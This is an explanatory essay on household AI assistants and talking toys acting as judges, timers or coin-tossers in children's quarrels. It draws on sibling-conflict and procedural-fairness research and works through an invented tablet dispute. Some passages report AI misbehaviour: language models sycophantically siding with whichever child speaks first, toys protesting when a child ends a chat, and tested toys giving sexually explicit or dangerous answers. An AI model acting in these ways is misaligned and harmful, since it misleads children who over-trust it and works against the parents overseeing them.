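# How household AI should act when children ask it to settle disputes

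## What children ask of household AI when they quarrel

Household AI means any AI system that children can talk to at home, such as a smart speaker, a chatbot on a shared computer, a talking toy or a home robot. Children use these machines mostly for games, music and questions about the world, but they sometimes bring up quarrels too. A girl who thinks her brother has had the controller for too long can ask the speaker whose turn it is, and present-day assistants can readily discuss that with her.

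When children ask a household AI to settle a dispute, it has four main options. It can adjudicate, which means hearing the dispute and deciding the outcome, as a judge or parent does. It can run a procedure that the children have agreed on, such as a coin toss, and let the result stand. It can mediate, which means guiding the discussion while the children decide the outcome. Or it can stay out of the dispute, either by leaving the children to sort it out or by deferring, which means declining to handle it and sending the child to a parent or other caregiver. Parents move between all of these in a single afternoon, often without noticing, but a company has to decide much of how its AI will respond in advance, for homes it knows little about.

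Children who quarrel talk a great deal about fairness, by which they can mean either of two things. Distributive fairness concerns who ends up with what, while procedural fairness concerns how a decision is reached, such as through equal chances, taking turns or being heard. A decision can easily be fair in one sense and not the other. A coin toss for the last slice of cake gives both children the same chance but leaves one of them without cake. A parent who cuts the slice in half without listening to either child divides it fairly, but the children may still call the decision unfair.

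### From scripted speakers to open conversation

The smart speakers of the late 2010s mostly handled one command at a time. *He Is Just Like Me* (Garg and Sengupta, 2020), an interview and log study of families with Google Home speakers, includes an example from a mother. Her son asked about George Washington, and the answer included Washington's birthplace. When he wanted to hear the city's name again, he had to ask for George Washington's birthplace in full because the speaker kept no reference to the previous exchange. Such a device could not follow a quarrel, which has at least two sides and many references to what was said earlier. The most it could offer was a small tool, such as a timer.

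Explore with Alexa, which Amazon introduced in 2023 as its first conversational experience for children, was an intermediate step toward open conversation. Amazon said it planned to generate tens of thousands of potential responses with AI, have them reviewed with the help of expert children's writers, and only then add them to the product. Present-day assistants can hold open conversation because they use a language model, a kind of AI trained on large amounts of text, which composes its reply while the child waits. The company can train the model, instruct it and filter its output, but it cannot have a children's writer check a reply, such as one telling a five-year-old he was in the wrong, before the child hears it.

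Assistants of that kind are now common in homes. Alexa+, Amazon's conversational version of Alexa, is free for all Prime members, who can use it through Echo speakers and displays, tablets, an app and the web, according to Hively (2026), in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*. In late October Amazon (2026) announced five more home devices for the latest Alexa, including a bedside clock and a 16-inch display. Parents can set up a child's profile. According to BGR's *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026*, the assistant then recognizes the child's voice and switches to a Kids mode that screens out explicit lyrics, blocks purchases and gives age-appropriate responses. The accompanying subscription, Kids+, is for ages 3 to 12, and a parent can manage up to four child profiles from one dashboard. In one Kids+ feature, the child suggests characters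 and plots for a story that Alexa narrates. This requires Alexa+, a Kids+ subscription, and either a child profile with voice ID or a device in Kids Mode, according to Amazon's *About Stories with Alexa*. An assistant's ability to tell enrolled children apart matters a good deal when two of them want opposite answers.

Google's arrangement is similar. A child under 13 (the age varies by country) can use the older Google Assistant on shared speakers and displays once a parent has added the child's account and voice. Google tells parents that if the home has upgraded to Gemini for Home, the child now has access to Gemini, the company's language model. Parents also control access to the separate Gemini apps. For those apps, Google asks parents to explain that Gemini is an AI tool and "not a person to confide in". A child with a complaint about a sister may find that advice hard to follow.

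Some talking toys, such as the Miko 3 robot for ages 5 to 10, hold open-ended conversations, and until recently they were easy to buy. In late 2026 Amazon removed toys from eight brands, including Miko, according to the children's advocacy group Fairplay. Amazon now requires sellers of AI toys to get approval first. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) also describes two new state laws. California will halt the manufacture and sale of certain chatbot toys for children under 16 for four years from January 1, 2027. New York will do the same for five years from February 22, 2027, for toys intended for children 12 and younger. Both laws target manufacture and sale, so toys that children already own may keep talking for years.

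The age printed on such a toy is a poor guide. In November 2026, a coalition of child safety groups found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Many listings promoted the toy for children as young as 3 but showed an age setting of 16 to 18. One plush rabbit aimed at the same young children could link to ChatGPT, whose terms set a minimum age of 13. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies youth and technology, had advised in January that children under 5 should have no AI toys and that parents of children between 6 and 13 should use "extreme caution".

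The best-known product tests of household AI had other aims, and the published accounts of them do not mention disputes between children. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report. Two gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026); two others listened to nearby conversation whenever they were on. The safety filters of the two worst toys became less reliable as the conversation went on, which matters here because a quarrel is apt to be a long conversation, with both children interrupting. The testers also noted, as Giella reports, that the Miko 3 protested less often than in earlier tests when they ended a chat. Such protests are relevant to quarrels because a toy that objects when a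 child leaves is poorly suited to telling the child to go and find a parent.

### What families did with the older speakers

Research on actual appeals to a machine is thin and predates language models. In *Parenting with Alexa*, Beneteau, Boone, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced a smart speaker to ten families with children for four weeks. They interviewed each whole family before and after, and made audio recordings at home of parents and children using the device. They found that the speaker fostered communication, disrupted access, and augmented parenting, meaning that parents used it to pursue aims they already had. They attributed all three effects to the device being in a shared space where anyone can use it by speaking. A child too young to type can appeal to it as easily as an older sister can. They also noted that the speaker itself sometimes caused conflict.

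In *Parenting with Alexa While the Family is at Home*, a short piece of advice for parents from the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, Beneteau reports that some parents and children called their Echo Dot a neutral third-party mediator. Parents set its timer so that children would share toys, and one child used random numbers to help decide when to start an activity. Neither is mediation in the strict sense, because the speaker guided no discussion and only carried out a procedure that a person had picked. The parents brought the speaker into disputes, and the account mentions no quarrel behind the child's example. The study therefore supports the claim that families found a speaker useful as a neutral instrument, but it is weaker support for the idea that children turn to one of their own accord and ask it who is right. The study also lasted only four weeks, so the appeal of a new gadget could account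 for some of what the families did.

Garg and Sengupta had a much longer record, the activity logs of 18 families with Google Home speakers, which covered an average of 58 weeks per family. The logs contained 38,465 commands from May 2017 to April 2019, 10,315 of them from children. The researchers sorted the commands into 29 categories and interviewed parents and children separately. The children mostly played games, listened to music, looked things up and made conversation, some of it affectionate ("I miss you Google"). Settling disputes does not appear among their main uses, and when siblings spent time at the speaker together, it was for entertainment.

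The logs are too limited to show that children do not take quarrels to a speaker. Only seven of the 18 families had more than one child, so children in the other eleven had no siblings at home to quarrel with. Families could also withhold any part of the log, and a parent might well have left out an ugly scene over the television. Finally, the logs record only the words spoken to the device, not what happened in the room, so a timer that ended a fight over a toy would presumably be classified as a use of the clock.

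The interviews include one practice that comes close to an appeal, though here too the adults started it. Until the end of 2018, Google Home had a "repeat after me" command that made the device repeat what a person had just said. Parents in five families used it to pass instructions to their children, because the children obeyed when the words came from the device. One father admitted that this worked better than asking directly, and worried about what it meant for his own role.

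Nobody seems to have measured how often children appeal to a machine when they quarrel. Neither of these studies was designed to count such appeals, and in both, children used devices that could not have followed an account of a quarrel. Children may ask more of an assistant that can. Other research on children and machines uses robots, often in a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person controls a machine that seems to act by itself. Such a study can show how children respond to a competent machine, but not whether the assistants in their homes are competent.

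### What brothers and sisters quarrel about

Researchers who have observed preschool siblings at home have generally recorded several quarrels an hour, though the count depends on what the observer counts as a quarrel. A speaker that replied to every one would therefore speak several times an hour. Most quarrels are short, and they are most often about possession, such as who has a toy, who had it before, or who owns it. Many end without a settlement because one child gives in or wanders off, or a parent arrives. Children less often work out a compromise themselves.

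As children get older, more of their arguments are about equal treatment. One example is the entitlement dispute, a quarrel over the use of something that belongs to the whole family, such as the television. Chores cause similar arguments, except that each child wants the smaller share.

Some evidence suggests that these quarrels matter more than they appear to. *Topics of Teen Sibling Fights Affect Anxiety, Depression, Self-Esteem* (2012), a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development, describes a study in which Campione-Barr, Greer and Kruse followed 145 pairs of siblings, with average ages of 15 and 12, for a year. The teenagers rated how often they fought about each topic on a list and how heated the fights became. Those who fought over equality and fairness, such as whose turn it was to empty the dishwasher, were more depressed a year later. Fights over personal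 space, such as borrowing clothes without asking, were associated with more anxiety and lower self-esteem. How often siblings fought over equality predicted depression, but how heated those fights were did not.

The study does not show that unfairly divided chores make teenagers depressed. Teenagers who were more depressed and anxious also had more conflict with their siblings a year later. The families were mostly European American and middle-class, and the children were much older than those who talk to plush toys. Still, the finding about frequency suggests that if having the same argument every evening is what wears on a child, a household assistant would help more with an arrangement that prevents tomorrow's argument than with a good answer tonight. Campione-Barr similarly recommends structured trade-offs in chores and equal time with shared items such as video games, so that siblings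 have fewer occasions to compare themselves unfavorably with each other.

### Four kinds of request

A child who says "Alexa, tell him!" may want any of several things, and a reply that suits one may be wrong for another.

Sometimes children disagree about a fact, such as whether a whale is a fish or how long it is until dinner. If the AI has the information, it can answer, and that may well end the quarrel. Smart speakers have always answered questions like these, and few people would object to it. But many factual questions in a quarrel are about what happened in the playroom in the last ten minutes, and general knowledge can't answer those.

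Children also ask about rules and turns, and it matters where the rule comes from. A language model can answer from its training, or by looking it up, whether a Monopoly player may build a hotel before owning the whole color group. A rule that whoever sets the table chooses the film belongs to one household, whose members may dispute it. If there is no rule yet, a child who asks whose turn it is wants the AI to make one.

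Questions of blame, such as "Who started it?", are harder to answer than questions about whales. They require evidence of what happened and of what each child meant by it, since a shove and a stumble can look the same. The answer also puts one child in the wrong in front of the other, so a mistake is an injustice, at least to the child wrongly blamed, whereas a mistake about whales does little harm.

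In the last kind of request, the child's dispute is with an adult. For example, a boy tells the speaker that his mother sent him to bed but let his sister stay up, and asks whether that is fair. Deferring to a parent looks like the cautious choice in most quarrels, but here it means sending him back to the person he is complaining about, who probably also bought the speaker and controls its settings.

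In all of these cases, the AI gets one child's account first. This matters because language models can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with or flatter whoever is talking to them. Children may also over-trust the AI, relying on its answers more than its reliability warrants. Sycophancy would do little harm if nobody believed the answer, as would over-trust if the AI were accurate. Families should worry about the combination, because the child who got to the speaker first could then get a favorable verdict.

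### The tablet case

An invented quarrel makes the possible replies easier to compare. Ana, who is 8, and Ben, who is 5, both want the tablet, and dinner is in 60 minutes. The tablet was a present to Ana. She has used it for 20 minutes today and says she needs 20 more for homework. Ben has not had a turn. Ana asks the smart speaker who is right.

The quarrel does not fit neatly under one heading, even though nobody has hit anyone, the sums are small, and both children have time to use the tablet before dinner. If the tablet belonged to the whole family, this would be a plain entitlement dispute. But it was a present to Ana, which gives her a claim that Ben lacks. A family may well expect a child to share her presents, and the speaker cannot tell from the word "present" whether this family does. Ben's claim rests on equality, while Ana's rests partly on ownership and partly on a need that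 the speaker has only her word for.

When she asks "Who is right?", she wants a decision about who gets the next turn. One or two facts would help, such as how long she has really had the tablet and whether there is any homework. But if the AI gives her the turn by saying she is right, it also says that Ben was wrong to want one.

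## The case for letting the AI give a ruling

Ana wants a decision, and the simplest argument for letting the AI give one is that she may not get one from anybody else. Perozynski and Kramer (1999) found that mothers and fathers most often did nothing about conflict between their children, although both thought that stepping in worked better. The number of quarrels is probably part of the reason. Siblings between 2 and 4 can have 7.65 disputes an hour, according to a count that Kramer (2010) cites, and an average dispute runs to more than ten moves back and forth. A parent who is also cooking dinner will not hear out both sides every time, but a smart speaker in the kitchen can do so as easily for the tenth dispute of the evening as for the first.

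Mothers often report giving a ruling when their children quarrel. Siddiqui and Ross (2004), in *Mediation as a Method of Parent Intervention in Children's Disputes*, asked mothers to report their children's conflicts by phone every day for a week. The children averaged 8.5 and 5.6 years old, close to Ana and Ben. Mothers without the study's mediation training adjudicated an average of 1.57 conflicts that week, stayed out of 1.14 and mediated 0.38. Adjudication included suggesting or endorsing an outcome as well as enforcing one, so some of these rulings were presumably gentle. The mothers reported only about three conflicts each, and they probably left out many of the quarrels they ignored. Still, children who already get rulings from their mother would not find it strange to get one from a speaker.

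### What happens when nobody steps in

The best argument for some kind of ruling is that when no adult steps in, the stronger child tends to decide how the quarrel ends. The evidence for this argument concerns parents, not machines. Ross and colleagues (1994) studied 4-year-olds with 2-year-old siblings. When parents did not intervene, the children broke rules of fairness and the older ones dominated the younger, according to the summary by Kramer, Perozynski and Chung (1999) in *Parental Responses to Sibling Conflict*. Perlman and Ross (1997) studied sibling pairs of the same ages and found that after a mother stepped in, the children used less verbal and physical force, opposed each other less and cried less. They also reasoned more and took more account of each other's point of view.

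For *The Development of Aggression within Sibling Conflict*, Ross and Martin (1995) observed 40 families when the children were about 2½ and 4½, and again two years later. Physical aggression occurred in every family, and firstborns were more aggressive. Parents responded to half of the aggression. The way a conflict ended showed the children that aggression was unacceptable only when parents intervened.

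Kramer and colleagues' own study covered 88 two-parent families with somewhat older children, aged about 4 and 7 on average. The children wore microphones while a parent listened from another room, late in the afternoon, when children are often tired and hungry. When parents ignored a conflict, more conflict tended to follow, and the younger pairs especially became more antagonistic. But the older pairs were less involved with each other and less close when their mothers intervened in any way. Ana and Ben are older than the average pair in the study, so for them it may count against a ruling.

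All of this evidence is about intervention, which is broader than adjudication. Kramer and colleagues point out that Perlman and Ross did not distinguish between forms of intervention. In earlier work with preschoolers' families, Siddiqui and Ross found that 42% of the time a parent intervened but the children settled the matter themselves. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the parent's arrival rather than the parent's decision. Parents are also more likely to step into long, aggressive fights, and a fight at its worst may ease a little anyway.

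A smart speaker can't do much of what those parents did. A mother can see the room, take the toy out of a child's hand and stay to check that nobody snatches it back. She also steps in without being asked. In Ross and Martin's families, parents were more likely to respond if the victim had cried, whereas a smart speaker normally waits for someone to say its wake word. A 2-year-old who is losing to a 4-year-old won't say it and then present a case. The child who does will often be the older and more fluent one, so a speaker that rules on request could help the child a parent would have restrained. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

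### A judge with no favorite

Relatives often take sides. *Family Members as Third Parties in Dyadic Family Conflict* (Vuchinich, Emery and Cassidy, 1988) analyzed dinner-table quarrels in 52 families. Relatives who joined a quarrel between two others sided with one of them about half the time, and they were about as likely to try to continue the quarrel as to end it. Parents may also treat sons and daughters differently. *Young Children's Aggression and Self-Assertion During Sibling Conflict* (Martin, 1997) drew on 18 hours of home observation in 40 families and found that parents prohibited boys' physical fighting more than girls', and more often let girls' fighting pass without a response.

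A parent's ruling can do some damage even when it is right, because the child who loses may take it as evidence that the parent prefers the other child. Kramer and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that children may see a parent's intervention on behalf of one of them as unequal treatment, which predicts later conflict. *They always disfavor me!* (2025), a study of teenagers, also linked feeling disfavored by parents to quarrels between siblings.

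When a smart speaker gives the ruling, the child who loses has much less reason to think that a parent favors the other child. An assistant that recognizes both children's voices can also ask each of them for their side before it answers, which a parent shouting from the next room often doesn't do. An assistant with no favorite child can still be wrong or biased, and a language model may lean toward whichever child speaks first or argues better. But the argument from impartiality rests on what the losing child can infer from the ruling, so it would hold even if the assistant judged no better than a parent.

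### Kids Court

Household AI has already played a judge in Kids Court, a skill (Amazon's word for a voice app) created by Adva Levin, a content writer and designer. The skill won the $20,000 grand prize in Amazon's contest for children's skills in 2018. According to *Kids Court, the grand prize winner from Amazon’s developer contest, disappears* (2018), a TechCrunch report, Levin called its main character, Judge Lexy, "an objective, quirky judge".

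When someone asked Alexa to open Kids Court, a bugle sounded and a gavel rapped. One child played the prosecutor and the other the defendant, and they could ask what those words meant. Judge Lexy explained how a trial works, took a statement from each side, called for witnesses and evidence, and gave a verdict. The loser then had to do something silly, such as try a handstand. A child who was still unhappy could appeal, according to Warkentin, who described the skill for the parenting site Tinybeans.

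Levin built the skill without writing code, by laying out the conversation as a decision tree in a tool called Storyline, and she kept adding verdicts and cases that children suggested. GearBrain's *Review of Kids Court* explains that the skill listened for many keywords and phrases, which influenced both Judge Lexy's next step and her ruling. In a system like this, a word that the designer anticipated can send the conversation down a different branch, while the rest of the child's story has no effect. Beebom's *There’s an Alexa Skill That Can Help You Settle Your Kids’ Fights* promised parents a "completely unbiased solution". The skill had no favorite child, but its rulings depended on wording, so a child who happened to use the right word could presumably beat a sibling with the better case.

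Levin thought that most fights were about children wanting to make themselves heard. She designed the trial mainly to let them talk out their differences and laugh them off, rather than to reach the right verdict. It also required each child to listen patiently to the other. According to Amazon's own article about the skill, Judge Lexy's pronouncements were "somewhat arbitrary", but the punishments were so amusing that children often forgot why they had been fighting. The article gives no figures for how often this happened.

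Fisher, in *This Israeli Is Making Alexa’s Voice Sound Like One Of Your Family*, quotes a broader ambition to make Alexa "an active member of the family" and reduce friction between parents and children. This is in tension with the argument from impartiality, because children who come to regard a speaker as one of the family may also compete for its approval.

Kids Court is weaker support for adjudication than it first appears. The children got a hearing with a joke at the end, but if the verdict was close to arbitrary, the process was much like letting each child speak and then tossing a coin. GearBrain reported that Judge Lexy had ruled on more than 7,000 disputes, though many of these may have come from people trying out a new game. It also noted that there was no information on whether anyone felt the outcome was fair. The reviewer liked the skill but thought it eased tension without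 really resolving problems. There seems to be no published study of whether quarrels that went to Judge Lexy ended any better than others.

The trial format also needs someone to accuse, and no one in the tablet case has done anything wrong. If Ana prosecuted Ben for wanting a turn and lost, she would attempt a handstand, and they would still have to decide who gets the tablet.

The skill disappeared from Amazon's store in March 2018, soon after its win. Amazon told Levin's company that this was a "misunderstanding" and that it was working to restore the skill, TechCrunch reported. The skill evidently came back, because Amazon named it a top 25 skill of 2018, and Amazon's *Build Premium Experiences for Kid Skills in the US Preview* later used it as an example of a children's skill with in-skill purchases. An undated profile of Levin in Amazon's *Alexa Champions* still lists the skill, but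 it may no longer open on a current Echo.

A language model can do the same job without a dedicated skill. Unless the company has restricted this for children's accounts, someone can ask it to hold a trial, and it can base its questions and verdict on what the children said. That removes the keyword system's worst limitation, but it also removes the safeguard that a child could see Judge Lexy was a game. A language model may justify its verdict with fluent reasons taken from the children's own statements, and a child will find it much harder to tell when such a verdict is arbitrary.

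### Facts and the rules of a game

A direct answer is easiest to defend when something outside the quarrel settles it. Suppose two children playing chess disagree about whether a pawn can capture the piece straight in front of it. The AI should simply tell them that it can't, because pawns capture diagonally. Both children accepted the rules when they started playing, and either can check the answer in a rulebook. The child who was wrong made a mistake but did nothing bad. The University of New Hampshire's *Recommendations for Parents on Managing Sibling Conflict and Aggression* advises parents not to settle conflicts for their children, but its example is two siblings who want the same toy, and its reasons for that advice barely apply to a question about the rules of chess.

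Families may play by their own rules, so the AI should say that it is giving the standard ones. It also has to notice when the question changes from what the rules are to what happened. If a boy says his sister moved a pawn while he was in the bathroom, the AI can still tell them which moves are legal, but it has no basis for saying she cheated.

Some household rules can work like the rules of a game. If Ana and Ben's parents had told the assistant that each child gets 30 minutes of tablet time before dinner, it would mostly be applying a decision the parents had already made. Questions about who is to blame or what someone deserves are different, because the AI may have neither a true account of what happened nor an agreed standard for judging it.

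### A ruling for Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben's parents have left no such rule. An AI that ruled anyway might tell them, "Ana has the tablet for 20 minutes to do her homework. Then Ben has it for 40 minutes, until dinner." This is a decent ruling because the homework gets done and each child ends up with 40 minutes, counting the 20 Ana has already had. It also settles who goes next without telling Ben he was wrong to want a turn.

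But it makes several assumptions. The AI has taken Ana's word that she has had only 20 minutes, that she has homework and that the homework requires the tablet. It has counted homework as part of her turn, although Ana could reasonably reply that homework is not play and shouldn't use up her share. It has counted only today's use, which would be unfair to Ana if Ben had the tablet all yesterday afternoon. It has also treated equal minutes as the goal and given Ana nothing extra for owning the tablet, a choice that many families would dispute. It has let a 5-year-old have 40 minutes of screen time before dinner, which his parents may not allow.

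Even if all those assumptions are right, the arithmetic doesn't determine who goes first. Ben could have his 40 minutes now and Ana her 20 afterward, and the homework would still be finished by dinner. To award the next turn, the AI has to decide either that homework comes before play or that the child who has been waiting goes first.

A parent would make the same kind of choice, but would know more about the household and would be there if it went badly. The AI could at least state its main assumption in the ruling: "If Ana still has 20 minutes of homework, she goes first." Ben could then object that she finished it at school. This would make the ruling easier to correct, but each objection would also reopen the quarrel Ana wanted the AI to end.

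## The case for running a procedure the children accept

If Ben objects that Ana finished her homework at school, the AI can't find out whether he is right. It could instead run a procedure that doesn't require knowing about the homework or deciding who deserves the tablet. A timer marks the end of a turn, a turn list shows who goes next, and a random pick such as a coin toss gives each child the same chance. In divide-and-choose, one child divides what they both want into two parts and the other chooses one.

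The loser may also find the result of a coin toss easier to accept, because losing doesn't mean that the child was wrong or that anyone preferred the other child. Kids Court's verdicts were close to arbitrary too, but it presented them as judgments. With a coin toss, the children know beforehand that the result will be arbitrary, and they can decide whether to agree to that.

### Timers for toys

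Families in *Parenting with Alexa* already used their smart speakers this way. Parents set timers for sharing toys, and a child used random numbers to help fix a start time. In *The 12 best voice assistant hacks for kids*, Curran quotes Colleen Oakley Tull, a mother of four in Atlanta, who sets a timer for about five minutes when two or more of her children want the same toy. When the timer goes off, Tull says, "they willingly give it up to their sibling." This is one parent's account in a list of tips, which would be unlikely to include a parent whose timer had failed.

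A timer also settles less of the dispute than it seems to. Tull still chose the five minutes, and one child still had to go first. If that child refuses to hand over the toy, the speaker can keep beeping but can't take it away.

Some parents in the Alexa study felt that their children listened to the speaker more than to family members. In her advice for the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, Beneteau cautions that nobody knows whether this would last or was only due to novelty. It probably depends on why the children obeyed. If they gave up the toy because a talking gadget was exciting, the effect should fade within months. It could last for years if they obeyed because the speaker's timer would end a sister's turn just as promptly, but then a kitchen timer would work about as well. Nobody seems to have compared the two devices.

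### What children accept

Better evidence that children care about procedures comes from experiments. Shaw and Olson (2014), in *Fairness as partiality aversion*, asked children aged 5 to 8 what to do with a leftover item that only one of two other children could have. They preferred a wheel that gave both recipients an equal chance to one that favored one of them. They also preferred the fair wheel to throwing the item away, which would have kept the recipients equal. When the choice was between the biased wheel and throwing the item away, the older children preferred to throw it away.

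Those children had nothing to gain themselves. In *Procedural justice in children*, Grocke, Rossano and Tomasello (2015) gave 32 groups of three 5-year-olds three unequal packages of rewards to divide among themselves with a wheel of fortune. The wheel was fair for half the groups and unfair for the other half. Children with the unfair wheel often changed the rules, and in interviews afterward they rated it as unfair. Ben is also 5, so it is encouraging that children with the fair wheel mostly accepted both the procedure and the result, even though someone in every group got the worst package.

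A coin toss is closer to what a smart speaker would offer. *The Development of a Preference for Procedural Justice for Self and Others* (Dunham, Durkin and Tyler, 2018) tested 108 children aged 4 to 8 with a two-colored coin, partly because younger children might not understand how a spinner works. Two recipients had a sticker each, and the child decided what should happen to a third. When both recipients were other children, participants almost always preferred flipping the coin to giving the sticker to one of them. When they could take the sticker themselves, the older half of the sample, about 7½ on average, still chose the coin 83% of the time. The younger half, just under 6 on average, chose it 60% of the time, which was not statistically different from guessing. When the recipients were other children, participants showed no overall preference for a fair procedure over throwing the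 sticker away, unlike in Shaw and Olson's experiments with the wheel, so children may like chance less than those experiments suggest.

Researchers disagree about why children accept losing a fair spin. Shaw and Olson suggest that children may object to partiality more than to inequality. Engelmann and Tomasello (2019) argue that children respond to what a distribution means socially, and that they accept unequal shares when everyone had an equal chance because they want equal respect. The disagreement matters for household AI because a speaker that tosses a coin as soon as it hears shouting is impartial, but a child may not feel respected if nobody asked him whether he agreed to the toss.

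An experiment with puppets suggests that children accept a decision more readily when they are asked about it. Grocke, Rossano and Tomasello (2018), in *Young children are more willing to accept group decisions...*, had 160 children, half aged 3 and half aged 5, share out stickers with a toy pig and a toy cow. Each player could have had two stickers, but the puppets always chose an option that left the child with one. Some puppets ignored the child, while others asked for the child's opinion first. A third set also gave a reason, such as a birthday, and a fourth gave the reason and then asked the child to agree ("Can we do that, please?").

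When the puppets asked children for their opinion and then overruled them, 5-year-olds protested as much as when the puppets ignored them, and 3-year-olds protested more. Only asking for the children's agreement reduced protest in both age groups. Before tossing a coin, an AI should therefore ask Ben whether a coin toss is all right with him, which is different from asking what he wants.

The same result is also a warning, because the children who agreed accepted a bad deal. Some did so reluctantly, and the researchers suggest that the children may no longer have felt entitled to protest after agreeing. A 5-year-old's "OK" shows that he will probably go along with a procedure, but it is weak evidence that the procedure is fair to him.

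All of these experiments used people or puppets rather than machines, and each lasted a single session with a few stickers at stake. At home, a brother and sister will want the same tablet again tomorrow, and over many evenings a fair procedure can produce results that look very unfair.

### A month of coin tosses

Suppose Ana and Ben toss a coin every night for the first turn. The chance that Ben loses on five given nights in a row is 1 in 32, but a month contains many stretches of five nights. Over 30 nights, Ben has about a 37% chance of losing at least five times in a row, and the chance that at least one of the two children does is about 63%. A family that tosses a coin nightly should expect a child to complain fairly soon that the coin is unfair.

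The totals also often end up unequal. Each child wins 15 of the 30 nights on average, with a standard deviation of √(30 × ½ × ½), or about 2.7. In more than a third of months, the split is 18 to 12 or wider. With strict alternation, the gap is never more than one turn, and after 30 nights it is zero.

For a dispute that comes up every evening, a turn list is better than a coin. The children can toss once to decide who starts the list. If they enjoy tossing, they can toss every second night and let the loser go first the next night. Their totals of first turns then never differ by more than one, and nobody loses more than twice in a row. The coin alone is better for things that won't come up again, such as the last slice of a birthday cake.

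Children of Ben's age can cope with taking turns. Grueneisen and Tomasello (2022), in *How fairness and dominance guide young children's bargaining decisions*, cite several experiments in which 5-year-olds, but not 3-year-olds, began taking turns of their own accord when only one of them could benefit at a time. Ana could probably help to write the rule. Grueneisen and Tomasello (2019) found that by at least age 8 children could make rules for themselves and had fewer conflicts when playing by those rules than when playing without any.

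A turn list needs somebody to remember who went last, which an assistant can do well if it keeps an accurate record. The list also needs rules for odd cases. If Ben spends Tuesday night at his grandmother's, he may think he is owed a turn, and Ana may think he missed it.

### Questions a coin should not settle

Chance is a bad way to decide who is to blame. If one of two children broke a lamp and a coin toss decides who gets in trouble, the innocent child will be blamed half the time. The children might still agree to the toss, especially the guilty one, who has a chance of escaping blame.

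A coin toss also doesn't account for need. If Ana really has 20 minutes of homework and a toss decides which child gets the whole hour, there is a 50% chance that the homework won't be done by dinner. A toss doesn't reflect how much each child has already had either, and children notice that. Dunham and colleagues asked children what to do with a sticker when one recipient had two and the other had one. In the older group, 88% gave it to the child with fewer without flipping the coin, compared with 58% of the younger group. The researchers always asked this question last, so some children may have been tired of flipping. Still, Ana has had 20 minutes today and Ben has had none, and a child of her age might well think a toss is unfair to him.

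A coin toss works better for a smaller question, such as which child goes first. The ruling described earlier works in either order, so the AI can leave that choice to chance with little risk. Someone still has to decide how many minutes each child gets.

### Dividing the hour

Divide-and-choose can also settle how to split the minutes on the tablet. The child who chooses can take the part he likes better, so he has no reason to envy the other child's part. The child who divides doesn't know which part she will get, so she is safest making two parts she would be equally happy with. Nobody has to find out how much either child wants the tablet or why.

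Suppose Ana divides the 60 minutes before dinner and Ben chooses. She offers him the first 30 minutes or the last 30, and he takes the first. Ana gets the last 30, enough for 20 minutes of homework and 10 of play, without having to prove that she has homework.

But Ana may know her brother well enough to guess that he can't bear to wait. She could offer him the first 15 minutes or the last 45. If he grabs the first 15, she gets three times as long as he does, and she can truthfully say that he chose. If he picks the 45, she is left with 15 minutes, five too few for her homework, but an 8-year-old might think that risk worth taking against a 5-year-old. Swapping the roles doesn't protect Ben either, because if he divides the hour badly, Ana can take the better part. A 5-year-old can see which slice of cake is bigger, but he has only a vague idea of how long 45 minutes is.

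The AI could insist on equal parts, in which case Ben would only choose whether to go first. That would prevent the trick, but the AI would also be deciding how much each child should get.

Someone also has to decide what the children divide. If they split the hour 30–30, Ana ends the day with 50 minutes, counting the 20 she has already had, and Ben with 30. If Ben first gets 20 minutes to catch up and they split the remaining 40, each ends the day with 40 minutes, as under the AI's ruling. Both versions are divide-and-choose, but the choice between them, made before the procedure begins, changes each child's total by ten minutes.

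### Who picks the procedure

An AI that picks the procedure has already decided part of the dispute. If it lets the children pick, each may prefer a procedure they expect to win with. In *Children's Inequity Aversion in Procedural Justice Context*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2017) offered 96 children in a northern Chinese city a choice between two wheels, one of them fair, to decide who got a large eraser and who got a small one, the child or a puppet sheep. When the other wheel gave the child an 80% chance of the large eraser, only 31% of 4-year-olds, 16% of 6-year-olds and 47% of 8-year-olds chose the fair one. When the other wheel favored the sheep, 88% of the 6-year-olds chose the fair one. Children might be more or less generous to a sibling than to a puppet.

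Requiring both children to agree gives each of them a veto, but a stronger child may be able to wear the other down. In their 2022 experiments, Grueneisen and Tomasello had pairs of 5-year-olds agree on whether to split four marbles equally or give three to one child and one to the other. They counted a child as dominant if they were first to take a toy the pair had to share. When the dominant child stood to gain from the unequal split, pairs chose the equal one 46% of the time, compared with 77% when the other child stood to gain. A third study, with more pairs and slightly different payoffs, did not find this effect. These children were the same age, and an 8-year-old may have more influence over a 5-year-old brother.

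The AI can check whether a proposed procedure is fair without knowing anything about the quarrel. If Ana suggests that whoever can spell "tablet" should go first, the AI can point out that she is bound to win and ask for a rule that gives both children a chance. Raising the question of fairness may itself help, since pairs in the marble experiment were more likely to choose the equal split when a child gave fairness as a reason. Parents can also choose a procedure in advance, when neither child knows whom it will favor. This is probably the best arrangement, though it only covers quarrels the parents have foreseen.

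### Whether the toss is really random

A child who can't see the coin has to trust whoever reports the result. Shaw, Montinari and colleagues (2012), in *Children Develop a Veil of Fairness*, let 566 Italian children aged 6 to 11 either take the better of two prizes or flip a coin for it in private. The older children were more likely to choose the coin. But 62% of those who flipped it reported winning, which suggests that about a quarter of the losers lied. (Journals have retracted other papers co-authored by Francesca Gino, who also worked on this one, over concerns about their data. According to a statement by Shaw on Many Co-Authors, a website where her co-authors report who handled the data, Gino neither collected nor analyzed the data for this study.)

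A child who asks the AI for a coin toss alone in her bedroom could repeat it until she wins, then tell the other child only that result. A smart speaker that announces the result aloud to both children makes this harder. Both should be in the room, and the AI should say which child has heads before it tosses. It should also refuse if the loser then asks for best of three.

However, the speaker's own coin toss may not be fair. When a language model answers "heads" or "tails" directly, it picks the word using probabilities learned from text, and these may not be equal. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) proposes a method for reducing this bias. A household assistant can avoid the bias more simply by using an ordinary random number generator and having the language model only read out the result.

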